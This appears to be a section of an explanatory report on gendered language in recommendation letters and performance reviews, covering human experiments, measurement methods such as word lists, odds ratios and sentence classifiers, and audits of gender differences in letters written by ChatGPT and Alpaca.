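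Hochleitner and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 514 academic economists saw a short profile of an invented candidate, called either Julia or Thomas, with three possible letters. The letters' closing paragraphs differed only in three sentences, which stressed ability, hard work or neither. The economists chose the letter most likely to make them offer an interview. In the other experiment, 959 graduates recruited online chose among three people of the same sex who had taken a general-knowledge quiz. The graduates knew only which letter each person had, and they earned more if the person they chose did well on a second quiz.

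| Recruiters | Candidate | Chose ability letter | Chose grindstone letter | Chose neutral letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Woman | 60.8% | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Economists | Man | 56.2% | 25.9% | 17.9% |
| Online graduates | Woman | 60.7% | 28.0% | 11.3% |
| Online graduates | Man | 54.5% | 31.5% | 14.0% |

Both groups strongly preferred ability letters, for women and men alike. Because the researchers controlled the wording, this is good evidence that the kind of praise alone can change a decision. The evidence for a gender difference is weaker. Ability letters seemed to help women more than men, and grindstone letters seemed to help them less, but in each experiment only one of these two differences was significant, and only at a lenient 10 per cent threshold. If the pattern is real, it goes against the expectation from Heilman's lack-of-fit account that a woman gets less credit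 for agentic praise.

Another 506 economists and 959 online graduates played the referee and picked one of the three letters. Overall, they chose similar letters for women and men, but differences appeared when the researchers split them by their views on gender. Economists unfamiliar with recent research on gender in their profession were 14 percentage points less likely to give an ability letter to a woman than to a man, while those who knew the research were 13 percentage points more likely to do so. The online referees split similarly by whether they held stereotyped views about talent and effort.

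This split needs some caution because the researchers had not registered it in advance, and whether someone knows five papers is a rough guide to their opinions. The online referees reported what they thought most recruiters believed, not their own beliefs. When the "uninformed" economists avoided ability letters for women, they mostly switched to neutral ones, whereas the women in the real letters got more grindstone praise.

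One result from the online study is harder to explain by differences between the candidates. Referees knew how many of ten quiz questions a candidate had answered correctly, and those with stereotyped views praised women's ability less often than that of men with the same score. The share of these referees giving a man an ability letter rose from 30 per cent for five correct answers to 69 per cent for seven, while for women it rose only from 28 to 35 per cent. These percentages are rough because the 280 referees with stereotyped views were divided among six groups.

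Many referees did not know which letter worked best. Among the economists, 71 per cent of those with a male candidate correctly named the ability letter, against 66 per cent of those with a female candidate. Among online referees, only about 40 per cent did, for either sex. Referees with stereotyped or uninformed views were more likely to think that an ability letter would help a man more than a woman. When Hochleitner and colleagues adjusted for these beliefs, the gender differences in the choice of letter shrank and were no longer significant.

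A referee might, for example, fear that a woman praised for brilliance will seem unlikable, and play down her talent to protect her. Telling referees what recruiters prefer could then help with little effort. But the economists picked a letter before they said which one they thought was most effective, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

### Separating wording from weight

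In a simulation, Hochleitner and colleagues matched referees with recruiters at random. They then split the hiring gap into a part due to differences in the letters' wording and a part due to differences in the weight given to the same letter.

The invented scores for Anna and Anton illustrate the method. Anton's original letter earned 10 points, while Anna's earned 7 from an evaluator who gave her less credit for each agentic sentence. With Anton's weights, Anna's letter would have earned 8, so wording accounts for 2 points of the gap and weight for 1. If the calculation starts from Anna's weights instead, Anton's letter would have earned 8 points to her 7, so wording accounts for 1 point and weight for 2. Both answers are valid, so anyone reporting such a split should say which weights they used. Hochleitner and colleagues tried several versions and got similar results.

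In the economists' survey, women were 1.1 percentage points ahead in hiring. Weight added 3.1 points to their result and wording lowered it by 2.0. When the simulation used only the referees with uninformed views, wording lowered it by 7.4 points and women were 4.7 points behind. In the full online sample, however, the letters slightly favoured women. Since neither full sample showed a significant difference in letters, the 2.0-point loss could be due to chance.

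The 3.1 points also do not mean that economists preferred women in general. Each recruiter chose one of three letters, so the differences between women and men across the three columns of the table must add up to zero. The 3.1-point figure is positive because women did better with the ability letter, which most of these referees chose. There is better evidence of a preference for women in a separate question about how likely the economists were to invite the candidate. They rated Julia about half a point higher than Thomas out of ten, whichever letter they considered.

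### Performance reviews

A referee writes for someone else to judge, but a manager often both writes the review and sets the rating. The manager may then write the review to justify a rating they had already chosen. Studies of reviews can show which words go with high ratings, but as evidence that the words caused the ratings, they are weaker than the experiments.

Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, studied written reviews and numerical ratings at a large American technology company. They distinguished "viewing", the behaviour that managers notice and describe, from "valuing", how highly managers rate that behaviour. They tested for a gender difference in viewing by comparing the language in reviews of women and men, and in valuing by comparing how strongly that language correlated with the rating for each sex.

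Managers were equally likely to describe women and men as having technical ability, but they more often saw women as too aggressive and men as too soft. "Taking charge" was associated with the highest ratings for men but not for women. In *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*, an article from Stanford's business school, Nittle (2021) adds that managers more often saw women as communal, though this did not lead to the top rating for either sex. Being a visionary did not raise women's ratings either. Having an advocate higher up in the company helped women but not men.

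Correll and colleagues examined 88 language features. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would make about four of them appear to differ by gender and another four appear to differ in their link with ratings. The result for "taking charge" is more credible because it fits existing theory, but a study of one company cannot show how common it is.

Each semester, students at the US Naval Academy anonymously rank their classmates. For the top three and bottom three, they must pick an attribute from a list of 44 positive and 45 negative ones. In *The Power of Language*, Smith, Rosenstein and colleagues (2018) analyzed the results for 3,349 men and 995 women. The data contained about 81,000 choices, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Performance Evaluations Hurt Gender Equality*.

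Women and men received similar numbers of positive attributes, but women received more negative ones, mostly words with feminine associations. A comparison of praise alone would have missed this difference. The fixed list means that the difference can't be explained by some students writing more colourfully than others, though it could still reflect real differences in behaviour. Because students must describe the bottom three, the number of negative words also depends partly on who ends up there. The Academy considers these evaluations, along with grades and fitness, when it assigns student leadership posts, so the words could affect careers.

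The newest study of reviews, *Gender stereotypes, language and performance* (Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern from the one at the technology company. It examined 1,054 evaluations of 164 assistant directors at an international services firm, and linguists marked the agentic and communal words in context. Women and men both received about 12 agentic words per evaluation. Every employee received one of two year-end scores, "performing" or "outperforming".

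Women whose evaluations contained more agentic words were more likely to get the higher score, but the number of agentic words made almost no difference for men. Women were 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to be rated as outperforming at 10 agentic words, and 7.5 points more likely at 20. The gap reached 36 points near 90 words, but presumably very few evaluations contained close to that many. Men's chances seemed to fall when female managers used more agentic words about them. Della Giusta and colleagues interpret this as a backlash against women who judge men in stereotypically masculine terms.

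These findings are tentative. The difference between women and men in the effect of agentic words was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, and it was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for differences between individual managers. The 1,054 evaluations also share only 164 final scores, so they provide less information than 1,054 separately scored evaluations would. Managers set each score together after discussing the employee, and many things other than the text could have influenced their decision.

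The results for agentic praise may conflict less than they seem to. Hentschel and colleagues found that people consider women as competent as men but less assertive. This could explain why an economist would readily give Julia credit for being bright, while a manager at the technology company gave a woman little credit for taking charge. Della Giusta and colleagues counted several kinds of agentic words together, so their results can't test this explanation.

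The effect of communal praise seems to depend even more on the job. It was associated with lower ratings when professors judged applicants for a research post, but with higher scores at the services firm, which formally assesses how well people collaborate. There, each additional communal word raised the odds of "outperforming" by about 5 per cent, with no significant difference between the sexes. An employer that rewards teamwork is likely to read "helpful" as evidence of good work, whereas a professor choosing a researcher may consider it irrelevant to the post.

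### When the wording changes but the ratings do not

*High-Hanging Fruit* (Wynn and Carian, 2025) followed evaluations at a professional services firm over time as the firm tried to reduce gender bias. Managers reduced the biased language in their descriptions of employees, but communal behaviour still correlated with higher ratings for men and not for women. One possible reason is that people expect women to be helpful, so they give men more credit for helping. The correlations can't confirm that explanation, since helpful men may also have differed from other men in ways that the managers valued.

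Language models could end up in the same position as these managers. Even if a developer adjusted a model until its letters for Anna and Anton contained equal shares of agentic and communal praise, a hiring committee or a second model could still give Anton more credit for helping his classmates.

A tester can check for this by taking the two invented letters about Anna, one in which she takes charge and one in which she helps, and scoring each for the same job under both Anna's name and Anton's. If the take-charge letter scores 2 points higher than the helpful one under both names, the evaluator values agentic praise but gives Anna and Anton the same credit for it. If it scores 2 points higher for Anton but only half a point higher for Anna, the evaluator gives her less credit for the same words, and a more forceful letter would help her only a quarter as much as it would help him. The tester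 should then repeat the comparison for another kind of job, because an evaluator that treats the two alike for a research post may not do so for a job on a children's ward.

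## How the register of a text is measured

A reader can see that Anna takes charge in one of the two invented letters and helps in the other. To compare thousands of letters, researchers need a program that turns each one into a number. The simplest programs count words from a list, and newer ones label whole sentences as agentic or communal. Both make mistakes, which can hide a difference in how the letters describe women and men or create a false one.

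### Word lists

A word-list program calculates what share of a text's words appear on a list:

share = 100 × (listed words ÷ all words)

LIWC, the program used in many studies of letters written by people, scores a text by the percentage of its words that appear on a given list. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024), a study of letters written by ChatGPT, gives the example of an 80-word text with 8 achievement words, which scores 10 per cent. An entry on a list can be a whole word or a stem, so "confiden*" covers both "confident" and "confidence".

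LIWC comes with more than 100 word lists, but Mihaljević and colleagues point out that none covers agency or communion, so researchers add their own. These vary a great deal. Mihaljević and colleagues describe an agentic list of 192 words, while the one in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) has ten entries, such as "ambitio*" and "outspoken". Trix and Psenka classify "conscientious" as a grindstone word, but Kaplan and colleagues classify it as communal.

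The invented letter in which Anna takes charge has 51 words. The ten-entry list matches two of them, "confident" and "independently", for a score of 3.9 per cent. The list misses the most agentic passage, in which she "took charge of four classmates, chose the design, and drove the work", because it contains none of those words.

A list can also count praise that isn't there. Take the sentence "She worked with a conscientious assistant." A grindstone list that includes "work" and "conscientious" would match two of the six words, or 33 per cent. A communal list with "conscientious" and the stem "assist" would also match two. But the sentence praises only the assistant, not her.

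Bernstein and colleagues took several precautions against such errors. They removed university letterheads, which often contained agentic or standout words. They left "confident" out of their search for individual words because it may describe the referee, as in "I am confident that she will succeed". They also read all 2,206 letters and checked that nobody had written "not brilliant". Few researchers could check a language model's output this way, because a model can produce thousands of letters in a day.

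Programs that use different word lists can classify the same text in opposite ways. Mihaljević and colleagues compared four programs that check German job advertisements for gendered wording, all of which draw on research into agency and communion. The programs assigned the same category (feminine, masculine or neutral) to only 11.6 per cent of the 86,132 advertisements that all four processed. One program classed 74 per cent of the advertisements as feminine, while two others classed more than 80 per cent as masculine. They disagreed partly because their lists differed, with "teamwork skills" listed as feminine in some programs and masculine in another. Cut-offs also affected the results. One program would have moved half of its masculine advertisements to the feminine category if it had simply compared the counts of feminine and masculine words. Another matched parts of words, so it counted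 "Pflegefachkraft", a nursing professional, as communal for "Pflege" (care) and agentic for "Kraft" (strength).

Researchers must also decide whether repetition counts. Suppose two sets each contain ten letters, all of equal length. In the first set, one letter uses "brilliant" five times, and in the second, five letters use it once each. The word makes up the same share of the text in both sets, but it appears in 10 per cent of the letters in the first and 50 per cent in the second. Bernstein and colleagues measured long word lists by their share of all words, and single words by the share of letters that contained them. They reasoned that a referee who never mentions "research" sends a strong signal, whereas a second mention adds little.

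### Odds ratios

An odds ratio shows how much more typical a word is of one group's letters than of another's. To calculate it for an adjective, Wan and colleagues divide its number of occurrences in letters for men by the number of all other adjectives in those letters. They do the same for women, then divide the men's result by the women's:

odds ratio = [m ÷ (M − m)] ÷ [w ÷ (W − w)]

Here m and w are the word's occurrences in letters for men and women, and M and W are the total numbers of adjectives in each set. Suppose "confident" accounts for 30 of 1,000 adjectives in the letters for Anton and 20 of 1,000 in those for Anna. The odds are 30 ÷ 970 for Anton and 20 ÷ 980 for Anna, so the odds ratio is about 1.5. The word is more typical of the men's letters if the ratio is above 1 and of the women's if it is below 1.

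Researchers can calculate the odds ratio for every adjective and rank the results, which may reveal differences in words that nobody thought to put on a list. But rare words can reach the top of the ranking by chance. A word that occurs three times in Anton's letters and once in Anna's has an odds ratio of about 3, twice that of "confident", based on only four occurrences. When Wan and colleagues ranked adjectives in letters by Alpaca, a chatbot from Stanford, "orange" was among the ten most typical of men. For a smaller set of 120 letters, they avoided the problem by calculating the ratio for whole categories, such as all agentic words together.

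### Sentence classifiers

A sentence classifier labels sentences without using a word list. Its developers take a pretrained language model and adjust its parameters until its labels mostly match the ones people gave to a set of example sentences. Because the model processes the whole sentence, it can label "She took charge of four classmates" as agentic even if those words never appeared together in the training data.

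How well the classifier works depends on the labelled sentences it is trained on. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, built the Language Agency Classification dataset. They split Wikipedia biographies into sentences and had GPT-3.5 write an agentic and a communal version of each one. In the example they gave the model, the agentic person is "achievement-oriented" and has experience "being in charge of people and projects", while the communal person is "people-oriented" and has experience "being a part of" teams and projects. Because every sentence has both versions, the classifier is less likely to learn that, for example, sentences about engineers are always agentic.

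Two native speakers of English then labelled each version as agentic, communal or neutral. Wan and Chang removed meaningless and ambiguous sentences and settled the rest by majority vote, counting the label GPT-3.5 had been aiming for as the third vote. A sentence could therefore keep its intended label even if only one of the two people agreed with it. In the few cases where all three votes differed, another person decided. The final set has 3,724 sentences, with 1,914 agentic, 1,810 communal and none neutral.

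Wan and Chang set aside 373 of the sentences as a test and compared several methods on them.

| Method | Correct labels out of 373 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| String matching with word lists | 174 | 46.65% |
| Classifier for positive and negative sentiment | 195 | 52.28% |
| Agency classifier of Wan and colleagues | 248 | 66.49% |
| New agency classifier | 342 | 91.69% |

String matching scored worse than guessing, probably because the lists matched few words in these short sentences and the program called every tie communal. Exactly 174 of the test sentences are communal, so a program that labelled every sentence communal would get the same score. The other performance figures that Wan and Chang report for string matching also fit this explanation. In ordinary use, a sentence with no listed words would add nothing to either count. The test shows that lists miss a lot, but it is little evidence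 of how well they work on whole letters.

The 91.69 per cent figure is also uncertain. With 373 test sentences, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. More importantly, the test sentences came from the same process as the training sentences, and real letters may be harder to classify. The older classifier did much worse on sentences from a different source. Wan and colleagues trained it on about 600 biographies that ChatGPT had rewritten, and it got around 90 per cent right on their own test but only 66.49 per cent on Wan and Chang's sentences.

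### What errors do to a gap

Suppose a classifier has the same accuracy, a, for agentic and communal sentences and for letters about women and men. If the true share of agentic sentences is p, the classifier correctly labels a × p of all sentences as agentic. It also wrongly labels some communal sentences as agentic, and these make up (1 − a) × (1 − p) of the total. So:

measured share = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × p

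The term (1 − a) is the same for both groups, so it disappears when one share is subtracted from the other:

measured gap = (2a − 1) × true gap

Suppose 60 per cent of the sentences about Anton and 50 per cent of those about Anna are agentic. With an accuracy of 91.69 per cent, the measured shares would be about 58.3 and 50 per cent, a gap of 8.3 points instead of 10. With an accuracy of 66.49 per cent, the measured gap would be 3.3 points. Such errors make a real difference look smaller, but they can't create one.

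If accuracy differs between the two labels, the multiplier is the share of agentic sentences labelled correctly plus the share of communal sentences labelled correctly, minus 1. A program that labels every sentence communal gets none of the agentic sentences right and all of the communal ones, so its multiplier is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and it would miss a gap of any size.

Errors tied to pronouns are more dangerous. For example, a classifier might be more likely to label a sentence "communal" if it contains "she" and "agentic" if it contains "he". The table shows invented results for such a classifier on 100 sentences about Anna and 100 about Anton, where half of each set is actually agentic.

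| Sentences about | True agentic sentences labelled agentic | True communal sentences labelled agentic | Measured agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna ("she") | 44 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 46% |
| Anton ("he") | 48 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 54% |

The classifier reports a gap of 8 points where there is none. Yet it labels 92 per cent of the sentences correctly for both Anna and Anton, so checking its accuracy for women and men separately would not reveal the problem.

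Wan and Chang's paired sentences give some protection, since sentences about women should appear about equally often with each label. But the classifier is built on a model already trained on ordinary text, in which "she" may occur more often near communal words. A tester can check for this by swapping the names and pronouns in finished letters and running the classifier again. A sound classifier will give the same scores. In the invented example, however, Anna's score would rise from 46 to 54 per cent once her sentences contained "he".

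### Agency score and ratio gap

After labelling the sentences, researchers usually summarise each letter in one of two ways. The agency score is the share of sentences labelled agentic, from 0 to 1. The ratio gap, which Wan and Chang use, is the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. A letter with six agentic sentences and four communal ones has an agency score of 0.60 and a ratio gap of 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points.

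With only two labels, every sentence that is not agentic is communal, so one measure determines the other. If A is the agency score:

ratio gap = 100A − 100(1 − A) = 200A − 100

If the agency score rises by 0.01, the ratio gap rises by 2 points, because the agentic percentage goes up by 1 and the communal percentage goes down by 1. The same result can look twice as large when reported as a ratio gap. In student reviews on RateMyProfessors, for example, Wan and Chang's classifier labelled 79.54 per cent of the text about male professors agentic and 78.77 per cent of the text about female professors. The difference is 0.8 percentage points in the share of agentic sentences, but 1.5 points in the ratio gap.

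Wan and Chang also report the variance of the ratio gaps across groups, which lets them compare more than two groups at once. For two groups, the variance is half the square of the difference between them. A difference of 10 points gives a variance of 50, and a difference of 20 points gives 200, so a model with four times the variance of another has only twice the difference. The variance doesn't show which group received the more agentic text.

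A single scale also doesn't show whether a lower agency score comes from less agentic praise or more communal praise. Suppose Anton's letter has four agentic sentences and one communal one, while Anna's has four of each. Both get the same amount of credit for leading and achieving, but Anton's agency score is 0.80 and Anna's is 0.50 because her letter has more praise for warmth. The studies of professors and of the services firm suggest that whether this extra praise helps or hurts her depends on the reader.

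Neutral sentences cause another problem. "I have known Anna for three years" is neither agentic nor communal, but a classifier with two labels must pick one. Suppose both letters have four agentic and four communal sentences, and Anton's also has two neutral sentences about dates and job titles. If the classifier labels those two as agentic, his agentic share will be 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 and Anna's 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50. Their ratio gaps will differ by 20 points even though the praise is the same. Such mislabelling may be common. Leading and achieving probably don't make up nearly 80 per cent of what students write about professors, since so much of it presumably concerns exams and homework.

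A better summary would count agentic, communal and neutral sentences separately. Wan and Chang's annotators already had a neutral label, so a classifier with three labels should be feasible. The formula that converts an agency score into a ratio gap would no longer work. A text that is 40 per cent agentic, 20 per cent communal and 40 per cent neutral has a ratio gap of 20 points, but the formula would give −20 from its agency score of 0.40.

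### Designing a name-swap test

In a name-swap test of wording, the model writes letters from prompts that differ only in the name or pronouns, and the same program scores them all. Each letter should come from a fresh session so earlier letters can't influence later ones. Kaplan and colleagues had assistants open a new private browser window for every letter.

A name can suggest age, social class and ethnicity as well as gender, so a good test uses many names. Kaplan and colleagues used 100 historically male and 100 historically female American names. Mao, Glenn and colleagues wrote 30 prompts but used only two names, Hannah and Eric, in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026). They then repeated the test with the name Alex and changed only the pronouns. The letters for Hannah had significantly more words from three of the lists than the letters for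 Eric. None of those differences appeared when both sets of letters were for Alex, but there was a difference on another list.

Chance may explain much of that. Mao and colleagues compared 30 features of the text, not counting two lists of openly gendered words that served as a check. At the usual threshold, one or two of the 30 would differ significantly by chance in each test. Kaplan and colleagues reduced this risk with a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the differences they report.

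The facts in the prompt can also reveal the original person's gender. Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and swapped the names and pronouns. One of the letters recommends an actress called "Kiril Renner", with the films, prizes and pop album of Isabelle Adjani. A model trained on articles about Adjani could associate those films with a woman, whatever name and pronouns the prompt uses. That would tend to make letters for the male and female versions of a biography more alike and hide part of the effect of the name.

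The comparison also needs many letters. Suppose agency scores vary from letter to letter with a standard deviation of 0.15, and Anton's average is truly 0.05 higher than Anna's. With one letter for each, Anna's would score higher about 40 per cent of the time. Averaging over many letters removes most of this noise. But a thousand letters from one prompt measure the difference precisely for that prompt only, so the tester should vary the job and the facts as well. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, even the direction of the difference in agentic words depended on the prompt.

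### Small p-values and large effects

To decide whether chance could explain a difference between two averages, researchers often calculate t, the difference divided by its standard error:

t = (average for men − average for women) ÷ √(s²/n + s²/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, which this version assumes is the same for both groups, and n is the number of letters in each group. A larger t gives a smaller p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. The effect size, d, is the difference divided by s, so it doesn't grow with the number of letters. The table shows both for the invented difference of 0.05.

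| Letters for each name | Difference in agency score | t | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 4.7 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 14.9 | 0.33 |

Anna's letters are behind Anton's by a margin that is not significant with 40 letters for each name. With 4,000, the p-value is tiny, although the margin is no larger. A tester can make almost any real difference significant by generating enough letters, so a small p-value is little evidence that the difference matters.

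When two groups are equal in size, anyone can convert t into d. If N is the total number of letters:

d = 2t ÷ √N

Wan and colleagues compared the percentage of agentic sentences in 6,028 letters by ChatGPT and reported t = 10.47. The p-value has 24 zeros after the decimal point before the first other digit. The effect size is much less dramatic:

d = 2 × 10.47 ÷ √6,028 ≈ 0.27

Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen letter for a man would be more agentic than a randomly chosen letter for a woman about 58 times in 100. If there were no difference between the two groups, the figure would be 50.

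The conversion assumes two groups of equal size, and there were 3,014 letters for each gender. It also assumes that t comes from the formula for independent letters, which is the one Wan and colleagues give. The letters are not independent, because letters for men and women share the same source biographies. The 0.27 still describes these letters, but the p-value and any margin of error around the 0.27 are less reliable.

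A small study could easily miss an effect of 0.27. Mao and colleagues calculated that their 30 pairs of letters were enough to detect effects of about 0.53 or more, so finding no differences would not have ruled out the smaller effect.

The 0.27 difference also depends on the older classifier, which labelled only two-thirds of Wan and Chang's test sentences correctly. The true difference is probably larger if the classifier's errors were unrelated to gender, but it could be smaller if the classifier was more likely to label a sentence "communal" when it contained "she".

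## Letters that models write from the same facts

Language models have sometimes described women and men in different words when the facts about them were the same. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 chatbots, and even then the differences varied with the prompt. In a later test of ChatGPT-5, letters for women had almost the same shares of agentic and communal words as letters for men.

### Letters from little more than a name

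Wan and colleagues published the first large audit of such letters in 2023. They began with 120 letters by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Each prompt asked for a detailed letter for Kelly, a woman, or Joseph, a man, and otherwise gave only one of five ages and one of twelve occupations, such as student, chef or dancer. They then counted words from nine lists and calculated an odds ratio for each list.

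| Word list | Odds ratio | More typical of letters for |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 | Joseph |
| Agentic | 1.18 | Joseph |
| Ability | 1.08 | Joseph |
| Leadership | 1.07 | Joseph |
| Standout | 1.06 | Joseph |
| Professional | 1.00 | Neither |
| Communal | 0.91 | Kelly |
| Feminine | 0.85 | Kelly |
| Personal life | 0.84 | Kelly |

The odds that a word was agentic were 18 per cent higher in Joseph's letters, and the odds that it was communal were about 10 per cent higher in Kelly's. The differences on eight of the nine word lists fit the stereotype, but this is weaker evidence than eight separate results would be because the lists overlap. Nine of the ten entries on the agentic list are also on the masculine list, and more than half of the communal entries are also on the feminine list.

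Wan and colleagues called this part of the study preliminary. Chance might explain the ratios, but the study did not test this possibility. Suppose Kelly's 60 letters contained 100 agentic words and Joseph's 60 contained 118. Even if ChatGPT treated the two names alike, a gap at least that large would occur more than one time in five.

### Letters from a biography

People who ask a model for a reference usually supply some facts, so for their main test Wan and colleagues gave the models short biographies from Wikipedia with the names and pronouns changed, 3,014 for women and 3,014 for men. To count as usable, a letter had to do little more than contain the word "recommend" and not be empty or garbled. ChatGPT wrote a usable letter for all 6,028 biographies, and Alpaca for 4,228, or 70 per cent. Two other chatbots of the time, Vicuna and StableLM, failed so often that Wan and colleagues dropped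 them.

Comedians, actors and writers made up 61 per cent of the people in the biographies, and none of the ten occupational groups was in science, medicine or business, so the results may not apply to the jobs for which people most often need references.

Three classifiers then labelled each sentence as formal or not, positive or not, and agentic or communal. Every difference between the letters for men and women favoured men. The table gives Wan and colleagues' t values and the effect sizes those values imply, assuming that half of Alpaca's letters were for women.

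| Measure | ChatGPT: t | ChatGPT: d | Alpaca: t | Alpaca: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1.48 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.09 |
| Positivity | 5.93 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| Agency | 10.47 | 0.27 | 8.42 | 0.26 |

Wan and colleagues count all six differences as significant, but they used a lenient 10 per cent threshold and tested only for differences in men's favour. By the usual standard, the differences in ChatGPT's formality and Alpaca's positivity were not significant. The agency result is the strongest of the three and nearly the same for both models, but it depends on the older classifier, which later labelled only two-thirds of Wan and Chang's test sentences correctly.

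In one pair of letters that ChatGPT wrote from the same biography, it called the woman "great to work with" and the man "a standout in the industry". Wan and colleagues picked such pairs by hand, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how common it was.

The rankings of single adjectives are less consistent. "Warm" and "emotional" were among the ten most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women, but "kind", "humble" and "generous" were among the ten most typical of its letters for men. In Alpaca's letters, "reliable" and "dependable" were typical of those for men, and "remarkable" and "illustrious" of those for women. Trix and Psenka had found roughly the opposite in letters for medical faculty, with more grindstone words for women and more standout words for men. The adjectives alone give little sign that the men's letters were more agentic, but rare words easily reach the top of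 these rankings, so the sentence labels are better evidence.

### What the model adds to the facts

A letter is usually longer than the notes behind it, and the model has to fill the extra space with something. Wan and colleagues tested whether the added material was itself biased:

1. They split each letter into sentences.
2. They paired each sentence with the whole biography.
3. An entailment model, a program that judges whether one text follows from another, decided whether the biography supported the sentence.
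4. They treated every unsupported sentence as invented.
5. They compared the share of agentic sentences in the invented part with the share in the full letter, and did the same for formal and positive sentences.

For both ChatGPT and Alpaca, the invented sentences in letters about women were significantly less agentic than the full letters. In the examples Wan and colleagues give, the invented passages describe women as easygoing and collaborative, and men as naturally talented and professional.

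Invented praise is a more serious problem than slanted adjectives. If Anna's notes say that she ran a project, "confident" and "supportive" both describe something she did. But if the notes don't mention helping anyone, a sentence about her willingness to help rests only on expectations about women, and a committee can't tell it from the factual ones. Invented praise for someone else can also hurt Anna, for example if Anton's letter credits him with leading a team that never existed.

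The test does not show that invention widened the gap between women and men. Wan and colleagues tested only whether the invented sentences were less agentic than the full letter for women, and only whether they were more agentic for men. The p-value for men was 1.00. In a one-sided test, a value that high means that the difference was strongly in the opposite direction, so the invented sentences about men were also less agentic than the full letter.

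Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of all sentences about Anton are agentic, but only 50 per cent of the invented ones are. For Anna, the figures are 55 and 45 per cent. By the test, the model would have amplified bias in Anna's letters, even though the gap between her and Anton is 5 points both across all sentences and among the invented ones. A better test would compare the gap in the invented sentences with the gap in the supported ones.

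The entailment model also cannot separate false claims from ordinary opinions. "I recommend her without reservation" would count as invented because no biography supports it.

ChatGPT wrote the 120 letters for Kelly and Joseph from prompts that gave only a name, gender, age and occupation, so it made up almost everything the letters say about the candidates. Any real difference between Kelly's letters and Joseph's comes from what ChatGPT invented.

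### One letter each for 200 names

Kaplan and colleagues also used prompts with almost no facts, but tested far more names. In May and June 2023, their research assistants asked ChatGPT, still on GPT-3.5, to write letters for 100 historically female and 100 historically male names. They used three prompts, for a research position, an early career award and a "kind colleague" award, and then repeated this with a longer version of each. They also generated 100 letters for Mary and 100 for James with the early career prompt, for a total of 1,400 letters.

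Kaplan and colleagues preregistered their predictions. They expected no gender difference for the research position, but for the two awards they expected more agentic and achievement words for men and more communal and social words for women. The table shows the results for the agentic and communal word lists.

| Prompt | Agentic words | Communal words |
|---|---|---|
| Research position | No difference | No difference |
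| Early career award | More for men | No difference |
| Kind colleague award | More for men | More for women |
| Research position in Colorado | No difference | No difference |
| Outstanding biological scientist award | More for women | More for women |
| Hardworking and compassionate colleague award | More for women | More for women |
| Early career award, Mary and James only | More for Mary | More for Mary |

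Communal words followed the stereotype whenever their use differed. Agentic words followed it for the two short award prompts and went against it for the two long ones. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that length may have caused the reversal, but the longer prompts also introduced new words, such as "innovation" and "compassionate", so the study can't separate the two explanations.

The result for Mary and James shows that a test with one name for each gender can be misleading. With the same early career prompt, letters for the 100 female names had fewer agentic words than letters for the male names, but Mary's letters had more than James's. Kelly and Joseph could be unrepresentative in the same way. Mary's letters also varied more in their agentic wording, so a tester who compared only a few letters for each name could find a difference in either direction.

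The letters included many invented details. For the early career award, ChatGPT credited Nicholas with technical expertise and groundbreaking discoveries, and Abigail with integrity, humility and a willingness to help others, none of which the prompts had mentioned.

Kaplan and colleagues report that the most consistent difference was in "clout", a LIWC score for language associated with status and authority, which was higher in women's letters for five of the six prompts. They suggest that ChatGPT adopts a paternalistic tone when it writes about women. However, social words raise the clout score, and LIWC's social categories probably include "she" and "her". Women's letters also had more social words for five prompts and more personal pronouns for four. All three findings could instead largely reflect women's letters repeating "she" where men's letters use a name or rephrase the sentence.

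The number of differences is also puzzling. For the long colleague award, 24 of 28 measures differed significantly, when chance would produce one or two, but only 10 differed in the predicted direction. The assistants generated the letters for the longer prompts by hand over several days. If they worked through the female and male names at different times, a change in ChatGPT between sessions could look like an effect of gender. Generating the letters for both genders in random order would rule this out.

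Kaplan and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance, used many names, and corrected for multiple comparisons, so their study is better designed in these respects than the audit by Wan and colleagues. But Wan and colleagues used biographies closer to what a real referee would supply, and their much larger sample could detect smaller effects. With 100 letters for each gender, Kaplan and colleagues had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.27, the size of ChatGPT's agency gap in the earlier audit. The lack of differences for the research position is therefore compatible with that gap, though the reversals are harder to reconcile with it.

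The studies may conflict partly because they measured praise differently. Wan and colleagues' classifier labeled each sentence as agentic or communal, so extra communal sentences lowered a woman's agency score. Kaplan and colleagues counted agentic and communal words separately, and for two prompts women received more of both. Together, the studies better support the claim that ChatGPT in 2023 tended to add communal praise for women than the claim that it withheld agentic praise.

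### How the audits use research on human letters

Wan and colleagues misreport one of their main sources. They say Madera and colleagues' 2009 study showed that gendered language gives men a higher residency match rate (the share of applicants who obtain places in American hospital training). That study was about applicants for psychology posts, contained no match rates, and found no significant difference between men's and women's ratings. Wan and colleagues also cite it as evidence that readers prefer to hire people described in agentic language, but agentic wording had no significant effect in the study.

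These errors weaken the argument that the measured gap would lead to fewer women being hired, but they do not affect the measurements of ChatGPT and Alpaca. The experiments by Hochleitner and colleagues, in which recruiters preferred letters that praised ability, would better support that argument, although those letters contrasted ability with effort, not with warmth.

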